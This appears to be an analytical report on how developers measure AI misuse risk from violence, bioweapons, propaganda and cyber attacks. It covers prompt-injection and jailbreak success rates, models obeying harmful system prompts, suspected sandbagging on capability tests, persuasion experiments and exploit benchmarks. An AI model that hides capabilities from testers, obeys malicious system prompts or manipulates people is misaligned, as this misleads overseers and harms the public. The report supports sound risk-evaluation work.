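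OpenAI gives figures for repeated attempts in a related test of a different kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. The testing company Gray Swan estimated that attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 8.5 per cent of scenarios against Astra and 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rates per attempt would be only about 0.6 and 2.1 per cent. Both models would look nearly safe to a reader who saw only those rates. These results don't measure how often either model would help with violence, but a low rate per attempt could hide a much higher rate over repeated attempts there too.

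### When the instructions come from the system prompt

A model may also refuse harmful requests in a chat but comply when they reach it by another route. In xAI's tests, for example, Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the harmful chat requests, but on AgentHarm, a public test of malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, it broke the rules 30 per cent of the time without any jailbreak. Grok 4 Fast had answered 8 per cent of AgentHarm requests with its reasoning switched on. The two AgentHarm results are only loosely comparable, because xAI tested Grok 4 Fast with its safety prompt in place and does not describe doing so for Grok 4.20.

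xAI also ran an automated audit, in which a testing tool builds a detailed scenario and puts the model under pressure to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14 per cent of the chat scenarios. The same model, in the same card, had a violation rate of 0.00 on xAI's set of direct requests. The two results don't conflict, since the audit was designed to find failures, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of the model.

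When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate rose to 32 per cent, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributes this to the model generally following system prompts better. That capability is useful to companies that build products on a model, because they write their own system prompts, but it also helps malicious customers, who can do the same.

Anthropic had disclosed the same weakness in May 2025, in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Early versions of the model were too willing to obey harmful system prompts, and when given such prompts, they complied with requests to plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. After several more rounds of training, it concluded that it had largely fixed the problem before release.

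That disclosure is more informative than a row of scores near 1 because it gives the kind of failure, a cause and the remedy. The cause was a clerical mistake that any company could make. The disclosure also shows why the route matters, because a test made only of direct questions from users could have missed the problem. However, "largely" is Anthropic's own judgement, and the model is no longer current. In later cards, Anthropic's refusal tests cover violent extremism, using both single requests and longer conversations.

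### Chemical and biological weapons

A refusal score counts an answer as unsafe whether or not it would have helped anyone. For chemical and biological weapons, developers also measure how useful the model's help would be. They usually start with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and turn the safeguards off so that refusals do not lower the score.

xAI's card for Grok 4.20 sets the model's scores beside those of people. On questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, the model got 54 per cent and the human baseline was 22 per cent. On a broader test of laboratory procedures, both got 79 per cent. The model was worse at interpreting scientific figures, with 66 per cent against 77. xAI writes that it was also worse at planning difficult genetic experiments, but by xAI's own table it was better, with 67 per cent against 60. The company adds that its human baselines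 probably underestimate experts working in their own specialty. In response to the results, it introduced filters that block requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

Scores like these do not measure uplift. A model may know more virology than most virologists and still be of little use to a beginner who can't tell which of its suggestions are wrong, or who makes mistakes in the lab. xAI similarly wrote of Grok 4 Fast that a high score means greater capability, "not necessarily increased risk". Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. As thezvi recounts, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tasks in OpenAI's own tests, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

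thezvi suspects that the model realised it was taking a test and held back. OpenAI did report more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when someone is evaluating it, though recognising a test is a long way from deliberately failing it. If models do hold back, capability tests will understate inherent risk. In a refusal test the same awareness could make a model look safer than it is, because it might refuse an examiner and help a customer.

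Developers can measure uplift directly by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, asking participants to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. But a written plan tests knowledge, and most of the difficulty of making a weapon may be in the laboratory work.

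In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with access to language models or with only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of practical tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

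The headline result is reassuring, but it does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with the models nearly doubling the completion rate or sharply reducing it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

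The results on individual tasks, however, are weak evidence that models helped. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a small benefit, but no benefit is well within that range.

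The trial's volunteers, who had a few weeks in a supervised laboratory, had less time and motivation than a committed terrorist, but they also had equipment and materials that a terrorist would struggle to get. Someone with a biology degree might gain more from a model than a novice, because they could carry out its advice. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which came out more than a year later.

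### Why there is no such trial for conventional attacks

No developer's card reports a comparable trial for shootings, bombings or vehicle attacks. One explanation is that developers have set no threshold for these attacks, so no decision would depend on a trial, which would cost money and might produce an embarrassing result.

Biological skills are also easier to test than the ability to carry out a conventional attack. Researchers can have participants grow a harmless virus, because a person who can grow one virus has many of the skills needed to grow another. There is no equally good substitute for a bombing. Many conventional attacks also require so little skill that a model can hardly make them easier. If nearly everyone in the group using only the internet could produce a workable plan, the group with the model would have no room to do better, and the trial would show no uplift however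 capable the model was. Willingness to kill and the ability to avoid attention beforehand are scarcer, but a laboratory cannot reproduce them.

That argument works well for an attack with a car or a kitchen knife. It is less convincing for explosives, where beginners often fail, or for a coordinated attack on a guarded site. Patient, tailored advice might help most in these cases, and researchers could study them on paper, much as Anthropic studied biological planning. Volunteers could use the internet, with or without a model, to plan an attack on a fictional site, and counter-terrorism officers could score the plans without knowing who had used a model. If half of the volunteers without a model produced a workable plan, the trial would need about 385 people in each group to detect a rise to 60 per cent among those with one. Researchers would have to keep the plans secret but could publish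 the scores.

Even a large trial would measure only part of the risk: how much a model helps people who have already agreed to make a plan. A model could also affect how many people attempt an attack, by encouraging someone who is hesitating or by talking him out of it. No trial could ethically assign people at risk of violence to a model that encourages them. OpenAI's test conversations with hidden intent come closest to measuring this effect because they check whether the model de-escalates, but they grade only the model's replies, not how those replies affect what the person does next.

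## How do developers measure help with propaganda?

Researchers can assign people to a chatbot that argues for a government policy, then check whether their opinions have changed. Two recent projects did this with about 17,000 people in total. Assigning people to a chatbot that encourages violence would be unethical, so there is much better evidence on how models affect people's opinions than on how they affect would-be attackers. It is harder to work out what that evidence means for propagandists, who might want more text for the same money, more persuasive text, or help running accounts and finding an audience.

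Propagandists need different kinds of help. A government that owns television channels may only want cheaper writers, while a small group with no followers first needs an audience. A model that is bad at one task, such as writing propaganda, may still be useful for another, such as finding an audience.

### What a conversation costs

The tests that Anthropic, Google and xAI describe don't measure cost, perhaps because nobody doubts that models write cheaply. A rough estimate is easy to make from the conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders, mostly on British policy. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words.

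Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Six replies of that length come to about 2,400 tokens, or 10 cents. The model also rereads the conversation before each reply, which adds slightly less than 10 cents, so the conversation costs under 20 cents if the model does no hidden reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their least expensive human persuaders £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes, which is more than ten times as much. Anthropic's model might refuse a propagandist's request, but many weaker models are even cheaper.

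### Refusals and simulated campaigns

Refusal tests for propaganda work like those for violence. Besides the drop in Opus 5.5's results on influence operations, Anthropic reports that the model scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, though within the margin of error. Zvi noticed lower results on some general measures of harmlessness in the card for the newer Mythos 5.2. He was not worried, because most rates were still very high and he suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong.

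These scores are less informative about propaganda than about explosives, because a request for twenty posts about fuel prices, unlike a request for bomb-making instructions, is not suspicious in itself. A refusal test therefore covers people who reveal that they are running a covert campaign, which few competent operators would probably do.

Anthropic's simulated campaign tests capability instead. Among the tests from Anthropic, Google and xAI, only this one covers running accounts. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of the test as Anthropic introduced it for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a mock social network with moderation and opposition to the campaign's posts. The model must use the network's tools to run a campaign from start to finish. One of the two scenarios is a voter-suppression campaign that poses as a grassroots movement. Anthropic runs the test on a variant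 of the model with reduced safety training.

Anthropic reported that this variant of Opus 5 was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation", and that the fully trained model still refused. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card places that model between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 but doesn't show how close it comes to running an operation alone.

The autonomous test also sets a high standard, because the model must run an operation alone. A model that fails might still save a human operator most of the work by doing the planning and writing while the operator registers the accounts and deals with the moderators. The mock network's users are not real, so the test can show whether a model keeps a campaign going despite moderation, but not whether real people would believe the propaganda.

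### Persuading people

Google tests how well its models persuade real people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, explain the method behind the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine experiments on public policy, investment and health.

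Participants first rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards arguing for one side, and the rest talked to Gemini for at least five turns. In some conversations, the researchers gave Gemini a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the others, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a $3 bonus. The charities in the study were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

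On public policy, the closest of the three subjects to propaganda, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to agree to sign a petition. Neither significantly changed donations. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in nearly every comparison, so a test on British or American volunteers is a poor guide to how a campaign would affect Indian voters.

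The instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies on public policy that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but the model did not persuade significantly more people. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, though this does not show that they reduced it. Training a model to avoid such tactics would make it more honest, but might do little to make it less useful to a propagandist.

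Akbulut and colleagues say that they did not assess the model as a tool for producing campaign material. Their experiments therefore leave out posts written for people who never talk to the model, as does Google's threshold for harmful manipulation.

xAI's test of manipulation involves no people at all. In the word game, called MakeMeSay, an attacking model has 15 turns to get a defending model to say a codeword that the attacker may not use itself, and it loses if the defender guesses the word. xAI used an older and smaller model, Grok 3 Mini, as the defender and turned its reasoning off. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of games, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI gives no human score for comparison.

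xAI's reassuring conclusion would follow if winning the game were a necessary step towards persuading people, but the skills are quite different. The game rewards steering a conversation towards a word without giving the aim away, whereas someone arguing about taxes can state the aim openly. Grok 4.20 was also one of the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used as persuaders. Their main results pool several models, so they are not a score for Grok, but they are still a good reason to distrust the game as a measure of persuasion.

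### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues work at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research, and other institutions. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy proposals, talked to a persuader without being told whether it was human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

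The AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. All the human groups did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

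All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the last row, they also spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. No persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

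In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was therefore a little over three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

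This is strong evidence of capability because it compares the models with good human persuaders instead of a weak baseline. The models were also general-purpose and followed written instructions, so a propagandist would not need to train a special model to get a similar result. But the humans could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, both of which a professional running a real campaign would do.

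Those conditions matter because the AI seems to have won largely by writing more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced its 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the experimental groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up.

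The ability to produce a lot of text and the ability to persuade are not clearly separate, because within a conversation most of the persuasive advantage came from producing a lot of text quickly. The result also exposes a gap in Google's measure of manipulation, which counts eight tactics, including false promises and appeals to fear, but not ordinary false statements about the subject. A model that calmly made thirty factual claims, ten of them false, could score well on it.

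### Is distribution the bottleneck?

One argument against worrying about AI help with propaganda is that propagandists never lacked persuasive text. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that AI can generate propaganda at scale but argues that political influence is still difficult because it also requires an audience and a presence on platforms. Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point about their own results, noting that platforms check who their users are and that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades each of them.

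The reply is that propagandists have always been able to print leaflets, but a patient discussion with each reader needed one worker for every few readers, and models remove that limit. Such discussions could happen through existing channels, since political campaigns in some countries already exchange huge numbers of text messages with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

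Which side is right depends on whether a propagandist is short of willing listeners or money. Suppose an operator can reach only 10,000 willing listeners and already has enough crowd workers to talk to all of them. Going by the table, replacing those workers with AI would multiply the total change in opinion by about 2.7 (12.9 points instead of 4.7). Replacing debaters would multiply it by only about 1.6. If willing listeners are plentiful but money is short, switching to AI would let the same budget buy more than ten times as many conversations, on top of the gain in persuasiveness.

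The experiments can't show how easy it is to find people willing to talk to a political account. Researchers paid every participant, and Google required at least five turns of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues admit that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. If only one stranger in a thousand would talk to a political account for that long, a more persuasive model would help a propagandist very little.

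The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A propagandist who wanted lasting change would have to keep going back to the same people, so keeping an audience matters more. Fading matters much less for a campaign in the last week before a vote. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

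It is also unclear how much an operator would gain by tailoring messages to each person. In the research that Akbulut and colleagues review, one team found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive, while another found only small effects from personalisation. The conversations in these experiments certainly gave people replies to whatever they had just written. An operator can reply this way without knowing anything about the person beforehand, so safeguards that protect personal data would do little to prevent it.

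On this evidence, the distribution argument is right about people with no audience but weak for anyone who already has one. A lone extremist with no followers will probably not gain any by using a chatbot. But a government with broadcasters, a party with a list of phone numbers or a company with a popular app can already reach people, and could use a model to do work it lacks the staff for. CSIS makes the same distinction in its general framework, which compares what a model adds with what each actor already has. This is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about biological weapons, where developers are most concerned about what a model adds to a novice's abilities.

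### Why uplift is harder to define than for a weapon

In the trial of novices doing laboratory work, each participant either completed the tasks or did not, and uplift was the difference between the groups' success rates. Propaganda has no such clear point of success, because it can shift a person's opinion by two points or twenty, for a day or a year, and the shift may not affect how the person votes.

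The baseline is also much harder to choose. Without a model, a novice's chance of making a pathogen is close to zero, but people can already persuade one another. In the Hackenburg experiments, the same AI had an uplift of 12.9 points over a neutral chat, 8.2 over crowd workers and 4.6 over debaters. Months later, its lead over human persuaders as a whole was 1.5 points. A developer could honestly report any of these figures. Google's health experiments show how much the choice can matter. The model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. But the cards were written as focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive, so the poor result may owe more to them than to the model.

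Even a reliable persuasion score would not show how much harm to expect. Almost nobody has a good reason to make a pathogen at home, but charities, parties and health services all have good reasons to persuade people. The skill that raised money for Save the Children would work just as well for a fraudulent charity. The harm from an influence operation depends mostly on who is behind it, whether they hide their role and whether their claims are true, and a persuasion score measures none of these. OpenAI makes a similar argument for handling persuasion through usage rules and monitoring instead of a threshold.

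Propaganda also competes with other propaganda. If two rival parties adopt the same model, each becomes more persuasive, but the election result may hardly change. Adding up their uplift would overstate the effect on the outcome. It would also leave out the harm to voters, who might face twice as many false claims.

Developers could still measure help with propaganda, but they would first have to specify the actor and the task, as CSIS recommends for dangerous capabilities generally. For example, a developer could give ten experienced campaigners a mock social network and a fixed budget, and count how many two-way conversations they can sustain in a week with and without the model. This would measure the labour a model saves, which is probably the largest gain for an operator who already has an audience, without requiring the developer to estimate how changes in opinion translate into votes.

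## How do developers measure whether a model makes cyber attacks cheaper?

Developers still mostly publish how often a model succeeds at cyber tests, not how much cheaper it makes an attack. They have built much harder tests since 2023, when the GPT-4 card mentioned that the model could make some steps of an attack cheaper. It should be possible to measure what an attack costs and how much of that cost a model removes. Success is clearer for a cyber attack than for propaganda, because an intruder either gets control of a network or doesn't. Much of the work also has a market price, since criminals hire people, rent servers and buy stolen passwords.

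### The cost of one success

The average cost of a successful attack is:

**cost per success = (skilled labour + tools + computing) ÷ chance of success**

The sum in brackets is the cost of one attempt. Skilled labour is hours worked multiplied by an hourly wage, tools include servers and stolen passwords, and computing is mainly the bill for the model's tokens. Dividing by the chance of success accounts for failures, because an attacker who succeeds one time in four pays for four attempts, on average, per success.

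Lower costs matter even if a model can do nothing that a skilled criminal can't. Someone who expects to extort $1,500 from a small firm won't spend $2,000 on breaking in, but may well spend $1,000. A fall in cost can make more firms worth attacking, so the number of attacks could rise proportionally much more than the cost of each one falls. This would increase the number of attempts in the formula for residual risk.

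### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a corporate network to taking it over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a human would need an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens for each. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

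AISI gives no prices for these runs, so the prices in this example are illustrative. Suppose that an expert's time costs $100 an hour, tokens cost $5 per million, and tools cost nothing. Suppose also that each attempt by the model uses its whole budget and needs an hour of expert supervision.

| Attacker | Labour per attempt | Computing per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
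| Expert who always succeeds | $2,000 | $0 | 100% | $2,000 |
| Expert who succeeds half the time | $2,000 | $0 | 50% | $4,000 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | $100 | $500 | 30% | $2,000 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | $100 | $500 | 60% | $1,000 |

At these prices, the first version is no cheaper than a reliable expert and the newer one costs half as much. If tokens cost $20 per million, the newer version would cost $3,500 per success, more than the expert. The labour saving depends less on prices. The newer version requires less than two hours of expert time per success instead of 20, which matters most to a criminal group that has money but few skilled people.

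Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent for the first version and from 31 to 83 per cent for the newer one, which puts the cost per success at roughly $1,000 to $5,600 and $720 to $1,900 respectively. Because these estimates overlap, the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the model improved. The newer version also finished a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence because no model had finished it before.

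The range also leaves out some of an attacker's costs. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, there are no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. If failure is expensive, a model that is cheap to run but unreliable may not save an attacker any money. Suppose a way into each network costs $1,000, and a failed attempt alerts the defenders, so the next attempt needs a new way in. Each success would then cost about $5,300 with the first version and $2,700 with the newer one, compared with $3,000 for the expert who always succeeds.

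Actual prices are available for Zero Energy, a newer range that AISI spent five months building. AISI planted no route for an attacker and expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, without the public version's safeguards against cyber attacks, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens, while the fastest cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

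A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of 12 successes in a row. At a 78 per cent success rate, the tokens would cost about $215 per success if the median run is typical. This is strong evidence that the computing for a complete simulated attack has become cheap, but calculating the saving would also require an estimate of how long Zero Energy takes a human. AISI has published human hours but no price for the other range, and the two networks are too different to combine the figures.

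### What isolated puzzles show about cost

Developers have fairly recently added cyber ranges to their older tests, called capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge is a separate security puzzle in which a model exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These challenges measure one skill at a time, so they can show that a step in an attack has become cheaper but not that a whole attack has.

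The saving on a step can be very large. In an earlier study, the research organisation RAND gave people a set of these puzzles and let some of the people use the chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and even people with some security background found the harder puzzles very difficult with eight hours to work on them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human supervisor did little except deal with hung processes.

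A novice's chance of solving the harder puzzles rose from almost zero to almost 100%. When the chance is close to zero, the cost per success is practically unlimited, so a percentage saving can't express the change. But RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so its results can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of letting the model run commands by itself.

AISI uses its own puzzles to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model completes with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable, but says that the limit understates what models can do. With this limit, the time horizon is also a rough measure of cost, because it shows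 how much expert labour a nearly fixed amount of computing can replace.

Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more, on every attempt within that limit. At the illustrative prices used earlier, $12.50 of computing replaced at least $800 of labour. The labour figure is rough because AISI timed experts on only some of its tasks and has few timings for the longest.

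A model that makes individual steps cheaper does not necessarily make the whole attack cheaper. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, points out that a model may do well on individual tasks but fail when it has to put them in order or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. For a model working alone, its argument suggests that they overestimate the risk, because they miss these failures. A skilled person who can join the steps together would still benefit from the cheaper steps. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months, so even The Last Ones, at 20 hours, represents a small attack.

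### Exploit-writing benchmarks

An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw, for example to run the attacker's own program. Few people have the skills to write one, so benchmarks for exploit writing test models on a step that is probably expensive without AI.

One of these benchmarks, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code and the fix, and earns partial credit for reaching intermediate stages. It gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice. OpenAI reports a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested, but warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that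 instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra achieved code execution on this set much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, which Astra's memory of its training data may have inflated.

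Even if the model had seen none of the flaws before, a perfect score would not show how much each success costs. A model that exploits every flaw on the first attempt scores 100 per cent, and so does a model that needs five attempts per flaw, although its cost per success is five times as high if each attempt costs the same.

ExploitGym is harder and gives no partial credit. It has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The model must run code on a remote target, and another model checks that it used the intended flaw. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and used tokens more efficiently. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised version of Astra for approved security testers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports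 that this version scored 48.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Yet Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives a score of 39.5 per cent for the even older GPT-5.5-Cyber. A change in the test is a more likely explanation than OpenAI's models becoming worse before they improved. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it installing extra software.

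According to the same Neowin report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent on CyberGym, another vulnerability benchmark, and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so its score is a poor guide to its newest models. Both scores are success rates, so working out which model offers the cheaper attack would also require each model's computing costs.

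OpenAI comes closer to measuring cost with SRE-Bench, in which a model works out what a program does without seeing its source code. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent. OpenAI says Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens (the tokens a model writes) as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about a sixth as many per solved challenge (0.25 × 68.7 ÷ 99.2 = 0.17). Output tokens are only a rough proxy for money, because attackers also pay for the tokens a model reads, and a newer model may cost more per token.

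### Unknown flaws and the Critical threshold

The benchmarks for writing exploits start from known flaws, which a careful organisation may already have fixed. A flaw that the software's makers don't know about is called a zero-day, and no fix exists for it when an attacker first uses it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends largely on zero-days. A model meets it under either of these conditions:

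- The model can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of complete attack against hardened targets.

OpenAI tested Astra on hardened systems, which are systems whose makers have added extra protections. OpenAI's own experts set the model a goal, then only supervised it for safety and checked its results. They could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work on parts of the task.

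Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. The model adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In less than 12 hours, it also developed an operating system attack that turned limited access into much greater control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' makers and withheld the products' names.

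Irregular tested Astra on a separate set of 226 challenges using real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Astra's attacks on the browser and the operating system are good evidence that it can attack some hardened systems by itself. It is less clear that these count as "many", and Irregular's result suggests that Astra still could not defeat the strongest targets in Irregular's tests. The published evidence in September therefore fell a little short of the literal definition. OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical was still sensible, because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and waiting for examples from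 many more systems would have delayed stronger precautions.

Later evidence strengthens the case for the classification. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised version of Astra, and researchers directed it, so these results do not show what Astra can do without help. The industrial security company Dragos says it gave a model a simulated power plant and almost no other information. The model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software, which extends the evidence beyond browsers and operating systems. In November, OpenAI rated even the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, according to the model's card, as quoted by thezvi.

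The Critical threshold sets no limit on money or time, so a model could meet it even if each exploit needed $10 million of computing, while a model that cut the price of routine break-ins to $10 might not. OpenAI's High threshold is closer to a measure of cost, since it concerns bottlenecks such as skilled labour. For Astra, OpenAI reports hours but not what they cost. The 41 hours spent on the browser would have been 2,624 hours of agent time if all 64 subagents had worked throughout.

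### Why success rates are not enough

In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI considers whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that a severe attack requires. But the results it reports are nearly all success rates, some with token counts. xAI also reports scores on hacking exercises.

In the Astra card, Irregular estimated that Astra's computing cost per successful solution was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming that both models cost the same per token. If Astra's tokens cost three times as much, the saving would disappear. The estimate is also only a ratio, so it could describe a fall from $3,000 to $1,000 or from $30 to $10. OpenAI could probably have published dollar amounts, because the card's biology section explains how the company estimates computing costs.

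Success rates also depend on how much computing the tester allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied seven benchmarks, including AISI's puzzles and The Last Ones. Performance often kept improving well beyond the usual token budgets, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A test with a small, fixed budget can therefore miss much of the progress between one model and the next. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report how success changes with the amount of computing used. Results at large budgets would show what a rich attacker could achieve, and results at small budgets would be more relevant to a poor one.

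The highest point on such a curve may not be where attacks are cheapest. Suppose a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time with 5 million tokens and 60 per cent of the time with 100 million. If every attempt uses its whole budget, a success takes an average of 50 million tokens with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. A criminal willing to break into any of a thousand firms would do better with the small budget, despite its lower success rate. An attacker who wants one particular firm may have to pay for the large budget, especially if a failure would alert the defenders.

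### Turning test results into costs and risks

Some researchers have tried to estimate attackers' savings from AI by examining attacks stage by stage. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used records of more than 12,000 real-world cases of AI use in cyber attacks to identify seven typical sequences of stages. They then looked for bottlenecks, where attackers currently need a lot of time or skill and AI might reduce that need.

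This is more useful than an average over many puzzles, because the labour saved by speeding up a stage depends on how long that stage takes. If an attack took 10 hours of research, 60 hours of exploit writing and 30 hours of avoiding detection, a model that did all the research would save 10 per cent of the labour, while one that halved the exploit writing would save 30 per cent.

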